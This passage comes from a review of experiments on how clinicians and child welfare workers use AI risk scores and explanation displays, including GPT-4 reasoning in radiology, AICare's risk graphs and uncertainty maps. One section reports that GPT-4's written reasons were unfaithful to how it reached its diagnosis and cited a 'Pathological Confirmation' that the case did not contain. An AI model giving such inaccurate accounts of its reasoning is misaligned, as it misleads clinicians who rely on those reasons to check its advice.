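An earlier experiment with the same analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), had produced more favorable results for explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that half of its purchases were fraudulent, far more than analysts would see at work, and that it measured accuracy without counting the cost of each error. The newer design is more realistic, but it still had only three analysts, and they saw the displays in a fixed order, so some differences may reflect practice or boredom.

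### What experts relied on

The sepsis and child welfare staff had several other ways to judge a score:

| | TREWS | Sepsis Watch | Allegheny tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | Their own experience and published studies | Local tests and monthly case reviews | Years of use, with little explanation of scores |
| Colleagues | Recommendations from peers and department heads | A call between nurse and physician | A call worker recommends and a supervisor decides |
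| Training | Staff meetings with the developers | One-to-one sessions during shifts | Earlier practice at screening without a score |
| Independent information | The patient at the bedside | The patient and the full record | The call and county records |
| Overriding the score | Dismiss or pause the alert | The physician decides | Needs approval for the highest scores |

Independent information is probably the most important of these, because people can use it to resist a bad score even when they don't understand the model. The others depend on it to some extent. A colleague's recommendation doesn't help much if the colleague has never checked the score against anything, nor does the right to override a score if the worker has no other grounds for a decision. Newer staff may be more vulnerable. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether call workers who start after a tool is introduced, and so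 never learn to decide without it, would resist its errors as well as those who started earlier.

Clinicians and child welfare workers both struggle to connect the predicted outcome with the decision they have to make, and both tend to trust a model that agrees with them. They like lists of factors but get confused by inputs that make sense only to the model's developers.

Other difficulties are particular to child welfare. A nurse who doubts the 32% can count the woman's breaths, but a call worker can't see the child without sending an investigator, and whether to send one is the decision the score is supposed to inform. The agency that uses the score also influences which children enter foster care, so a high score could help to bring about the event it predicts. Workers may also reject a factor as unfair even if it predicts well, because a parent's old prison sentence carries blame in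 a way that a blood pressure reading doesn't.

The other large difference between the two settings is how much feedback staff get. A nurse soon finds out whether her patient got worse, but a call worker who screens out a family may hear nothing more unless someone calls again. Grimon and Mills had to link the county's records to hospital admissions across the state to find out what happened to the children in their trial.

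## Do other ways of presenting a prediction work better?

The screen could show the woman's 32% with a paragraph of reasoning, a graph of her risk since admission, or a range around the number, instead of three factors. The hospital could also ask the nurse for her own estimate first, or switch to a model simple enough for the nurse to calculate the score by hand. Each idea has supporters, but few experiments have compared any of them with showing the same prediction alone, and several measured only clinicians' opinions of the display.

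### Step-by-step reasoning

The most encouraging result comes from Spitzer and colleagues, who found that radiologists were 7.2 points more accurate when they saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning than when they saw only its diagnosis. The 20 cases came from a puzzle series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each had a short history and one or two CT or MRI scans. The radiologists typed their diagnoses rather than choosing from a list.

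In one case, a 59-year-old woman had a painful eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and many masses in her liver. When prompted only for a diagnosis, GPT-4 suggested a cancer that had probably started in the eye. When prompted for a step-by-step explanation, it correctly named melanoma of the eye and listed six points in support. When prompted for several possible diagnoses, it gave five, but melanoma was not among them.

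Prompting GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning changed its answers as well as their presentation, and it got one more of the 20 cases right. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time. When a bare diagnosis was wrong, they adopted it at least 25% of the time, so they were right in at most 75% of those cases. By a rough estimate, changing the advice from wrong to right in one case out of 20 should therefore add about 1 to 4.5 points to their accuracy. The reasoning itself would then account for roughly 3 to 6 of the 7.2 points.

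The adjusted results fit this estimate but are much less certain. In the cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format (apparently eight of the 20, judging by the percentages), radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, but the difference was not significant. These were easy cases, since radiologists without AI got 77.6% of them right. Adjusting for the time radiologists took and the length of the texts cut the advantage of the reasoning to 2.5 points. This probably overcorrects, because the reasoning was three times as long as the diagnosis alone and the extra text is part of what the experiment was testing.

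### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it did. The table gives the share of decisions in which radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, or the same as the first item on its list:

| What radiologists saw | Right diagnosis, sound explanation | Right diagnosis, flawed explanation | Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | Wrong diagnosis, flawed explanation |
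|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time when it gave step-by-step reasoning, about as often as when it gave the plain answer. They accepted correct diagnoses at least as readily when the reasoning contained mistakes as when it didn't. Neither result suggests that they checked the reasoning closely. It seems to have helped mainly by making correct advice more convincing.

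Radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of possible diagnoses were 9.7 points less accurate than those who saw its reasoning, even though both groups were shown the right diagnosis equally often. The list had it first in 13 cases and second in another three. Radiologists with the list apparently did worse because they tended to accept the first item even when it was wrong. Doctors often reason by comparing possible diagnoses, but a ready-made list may discourage them from thinking of others.

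GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so even the best format left them rejecting some advice they should have taken.

### Why did dermatology give the opposite result?

In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, primary care physicians gained less from a written rationale than from a prediction alone. The confidence intervals of the two results overlap, and a true benefit of 3 points would fit both, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

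The better advice in the radiology experiment explains some of the remaining gap, because in dermatology the same network made the predictions for every display. The source of the rationales may also matter, since GPT-4 explained its own diagnosis in radiology, while GPT-4V explained another network's answer in dermatology. But poor rationales can't be the whole reason, because Xu and colleagues found the same pattern whether dermatologists had rated the rationales good or bad.

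Differences in the case material are a more plausible explanation for these results than differences in expertise. The radiology cases came with a history, so the reasoning could connect facts that a radiologist could check, whereas the primary care physicians in dermatology had only a photograph. The radiologists were also working in their own field and the primary care physicians were not, but members of the public, who knew least, gained most from the rationales. Expertise alone would explain all three results only if a moderate amount of knowledge were worse than either a little or a lot.

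### Do the reasons show how the model reached its answer?

Other ways of presenting a prediction often don't work better. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that language models' explanations can be unfaithful to their decisions and so be of little help in checking them. Their own example shows one way this can happen, because GPT-4 named the eye melanoma in its first sentence and gave its reasons afterwards. A language model writes its text in order, so the written reasons can't have led to the diagnosis, although the model may have used the same findings. GPT-4 also put one of the reasons under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", although the case description includes only the surgical removal of the eye and no laboratory result.

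The dermatology rationales are a clearer case because they describe what a dermatologist might see in the photograph rather than what the separate network computed.

Rationales could still be useful if clinicians could tell good ones from bad ones. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026), dermatologists rated the written reasoning of several models. Two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, scored near the top for factual accuracy whether or not their diagnosis was right. Specificity best distinguished right answers from wrong ones. So a doctor who checks only whether each statement is true may miss a wrong diagnosis, but vague reasons should make her suspicious. Lay readers seem to respond the opposite way, since Zewe reports that they found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

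### A graph of risk over time

A score of 32% means something different if yesterday's score was 12% than if it was 45%. The heart specialists interviewed by Haas and colleagues asked for trends, and so did clinicians who helped design AICare, a system for patients with kidney failure and for women carrying more than one baby. They rejected a single fixed score because it didn't show how the illness was developing.

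In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare with 16 clinicians in China. AICare predicts death within a year for dialysis patients and premature birth for pregnant women. Its main display is a graph of predicted risk at each visit, which clinicians can overlay with blood results. Beside the graph, it shows a list of important factors and a summary written by DeepSeek, a language model.

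Each clinician judged five patients with AICare and five with a plain table of the record. With AICare, they were more confident (3.71 out of 5 instead of 3.29, p = 0.018) and found the work less demanding. The researchers compared accuracy for only eight kidney clinicians, who made 29 correct judgments out of 40 with AICare (72.5%) and 25 out of 40 with the table (62.5%). That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). The model alone was right for 80% of those patients.

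The graph got the highest rating for usefulness, 83 out of 100, and one nurse called the trend "far more valuable than a single score". But the experiment had no version that showed only a score. The plain table used for comparison had no prediction, so any benefit could have come from the prediction, the graph, the list or the summary.

Clinicians also found AICare awkward to use. It scored 63.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which the researchers call marginally acceptable, and about 55 at the two national hospital departments. Several clinicians complained that the graph became messy when it showed more than one blood result. The summary once flagged a digestive disease when the value in the record was zero, and a senior doctor said she couldn't trust a conclusion that contradicted common sense.

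*Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, published in January 2026, compared three ways of showing SHAP values over time for a model that predicted whether an intensive care patient would soon need a breathing tube. In the study, 206 clinicians answered questions about a bar chart, a force plot (which shows factors pushing the risk up or down) and a coloured grid that combined the SHAP values with the patient's measurements. They rated the grid most useful, and about 55% preferred it. But they answered 76% of the comprehension questions about the grid correctly, compared with 92% for the force plot and 90% for the bar chart.

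The grid may become easier to read with practice, and it includes the actual measurements, which clinicians often ask for. But the survey didn't test treatment decisions, and the most popular display was also the one clinicians understood least.

### Showing how sure the model is

A display of uncertainty should make clinicians trust a model more for some patients and less for others, so a rise in average trust is poor evidence that the display works. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed a network's outlines of infected tissue on spine scans. Showing them the network's uncertainty raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut the time per scan from 45 to 39 seconds. These are good results only if the physicians still corrected the outlines that needed it.

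In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues had radiation oncologists correct a network's outlines on prostate scans, with or without a map of the network's uncertainty. With the map, the oncologists worked faster and were less likely to edit regions of low uncertainty. Doctors should use such a map this way provided the network is rarely wrong in those regions; otherwise, the map directs their attention away from serious mistakes.

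Any display of a model's uncertainty can mislead clinicians when the model is confident but wrong. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 answers. For some of those images the uncertainty score was low, which falsely reassured them. The study had no comparison group without scores, so the scores may still have prevented some errors. The experts then saw an explanation of why the model was unsure. In four instances this made an expert more confident in the prediction, because the reasons matched the expert's own doubts.

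The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found two studies of displays that showed the AI's certainty. In one, the display improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain. In the other, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts. Outlines on scans and labels for blood cells also differ greatly from a range around a patient's risk, and Riley and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how best to communicate such a range.

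### Similar cases and medical evidence

Similar past cases appeal to clinicians because doctors already compare patients with ones they remember, but showing these cases has had little benefit in studies so far. Matching ultrasound images did not significantly improve estimates of fetal age, and example X-rays did not protect physicians from wrong advice any better than boxes did. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, another review, describes an experiment on sore throats in which example cases had no effect on clinicians' trust. If a display includes only cases with the predicted diagnosis, it will show supporting examples even when the prediction is wrong. A fairer display would also show the most similar patients who had a different diagnosis.

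Published evidence has an advantage over examples and attributions because a doctor can check it without knowing anything about the model. AICare's users wanted the system to link surprising findings to clinical guidelines. One kidney doctor said she would consult the literature after seeing the system emphasize sodium and a hormone she usually paid less attention to.

Two earlier experiments tested something similar. In one, expert prescribing rules did not clearly protect psychiatrists from wrong advice about antidepressants. In the other, adding a clinical interpretation to a SHAP chart made clinicians give more weight to advice about blood transfusion. Medical arguments can evidently persuade doctors, but neither result shows that these arguments help doctors reject a bad recommendation. Software that searches the literature for evidence supporting a prediction will have the same problem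 as the gallery of similar cases, unless it also looks for evidence against the prediction.

### Asking for the clinician's own judgement first

If the nurse records her own estimate before she sees the 32%, the number can't influence it. Xu and colleagues found almost no difference in final accuracy between people who decided first and people who saw the AI first. But Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which the order mattered, with suggestions improving diagnoses significantly when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis and hardly at all when they saw them afterwards. Deciding first may lead doctors to ignore good advice as well as bad.

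Another option is to have the clinician and the model judge each case separately, then use a rule to combine their judgements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. A simple rule might average the two probabilities or accept the more confident diagnosis. Combining judgements works best when people and the model make different mistakes, as they did in the glioma study.

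One of the datasets it describes comes from a 2024 melanoma study with 116 dermatologists. They diagnosed 15 skin lesions, first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with an explanation too. Because the dermatologists first answered without the AI, researchers can test what would have happened if a rule had combined those answers with the AI's and the dermatologists had never seen its advice.

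The method is harder to use on a ward. The nurse would have to enter an estimate for every patient, and she might know something that neither number includes, for example that someone has just mistyped the breathing rate. A fixed rule would also leave nobody clearly responsible for the combined decision. The method seems better suited to reading scans, where two radiologists sometimes already give separate opinions.

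### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read directly, instead of opaque models with explanations attached. If an explanation matched the opaque model for every patient, it would be a copy of the model and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some patients, and the reader can't tell which ones. Rudin also disputed that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful measurements such as blood results.

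The difference in accuracy between kinds of model varies by task. Five kinds of model for leg clots had nearly the same AUC, but neural networks clearly outperformed logistic regression in the pneumonia project of the 1990s. Predictions from images are harder to interpret, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor.

Readable models are most clearly useful when something has gone wrong, as with a mistyped breathing rate in NEWS or the pneumonia model's rule about asthma. But people may still misinterpret a model when they can see each step. The inputs of a regression model confused the Colorado screeners, and the clinicians in Pavia gave their lowest ratings to the one readable model they saw.

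There is little evidence on whether clinicians make better decisions with such models. In the sore throat experiment, clinicians rated their trust in the Centor score, a short checklist of symptoms and signs, at 4.95, and their trust in an AI system that showed each feature's contribution at 4.62. The gap is small, and many doctors have used the Centor score for years, so familiarity could explain it. Higher agreement with the AI was associated with lower trust.

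*Impact of the VTE-PREDICT calculator on clinicians’ decision making in fictional patients* reports a randomised trial in which clinicians chose how long to treat patients after a blood clot. Most of those who used the calculator found it useful and said it had contributed to their decisions, but it had little or no effect on those decisions. Many were used to relying on the general risk of another clot instead of an individual's risk, and 10% did not find the calculator's figures credible.

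None of these studies compared the decisions of clinicians given a readable model with those of clinicians given an equally accurate opaque model and an explanation. Rudin's argument about faithfulness holds without such a trial, because a readable model needs no separate explanation that could misrepresent it. But the argument doesn't show whether a hurried nurse would catch more errors with a readable model.

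### Training people to read the display

Many clinicians misread SHAP charts, so teaching them what the bars mean could help. Several experiments included some instruction, but each gave all its participants the same instruction, so the results can't show how much it helped. The Pavia clinicians watched a video, Rago and colleagues put a short explanation next to each display, and AICare's users had a ten-minute tutorial that warned them the system could be wrong.

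*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that general teaching about AI did not change participants' trust, but showing clinicians how well the system performed increased it. Knowing more about AI either had no effect on their decisions or made them worse.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that gave some AI-trained physicians wrong advice and others error-free advice. The trial can measure how much wrong advice harms trained physicians' diagnostic reasoning, but it can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse, because both groups had the training.
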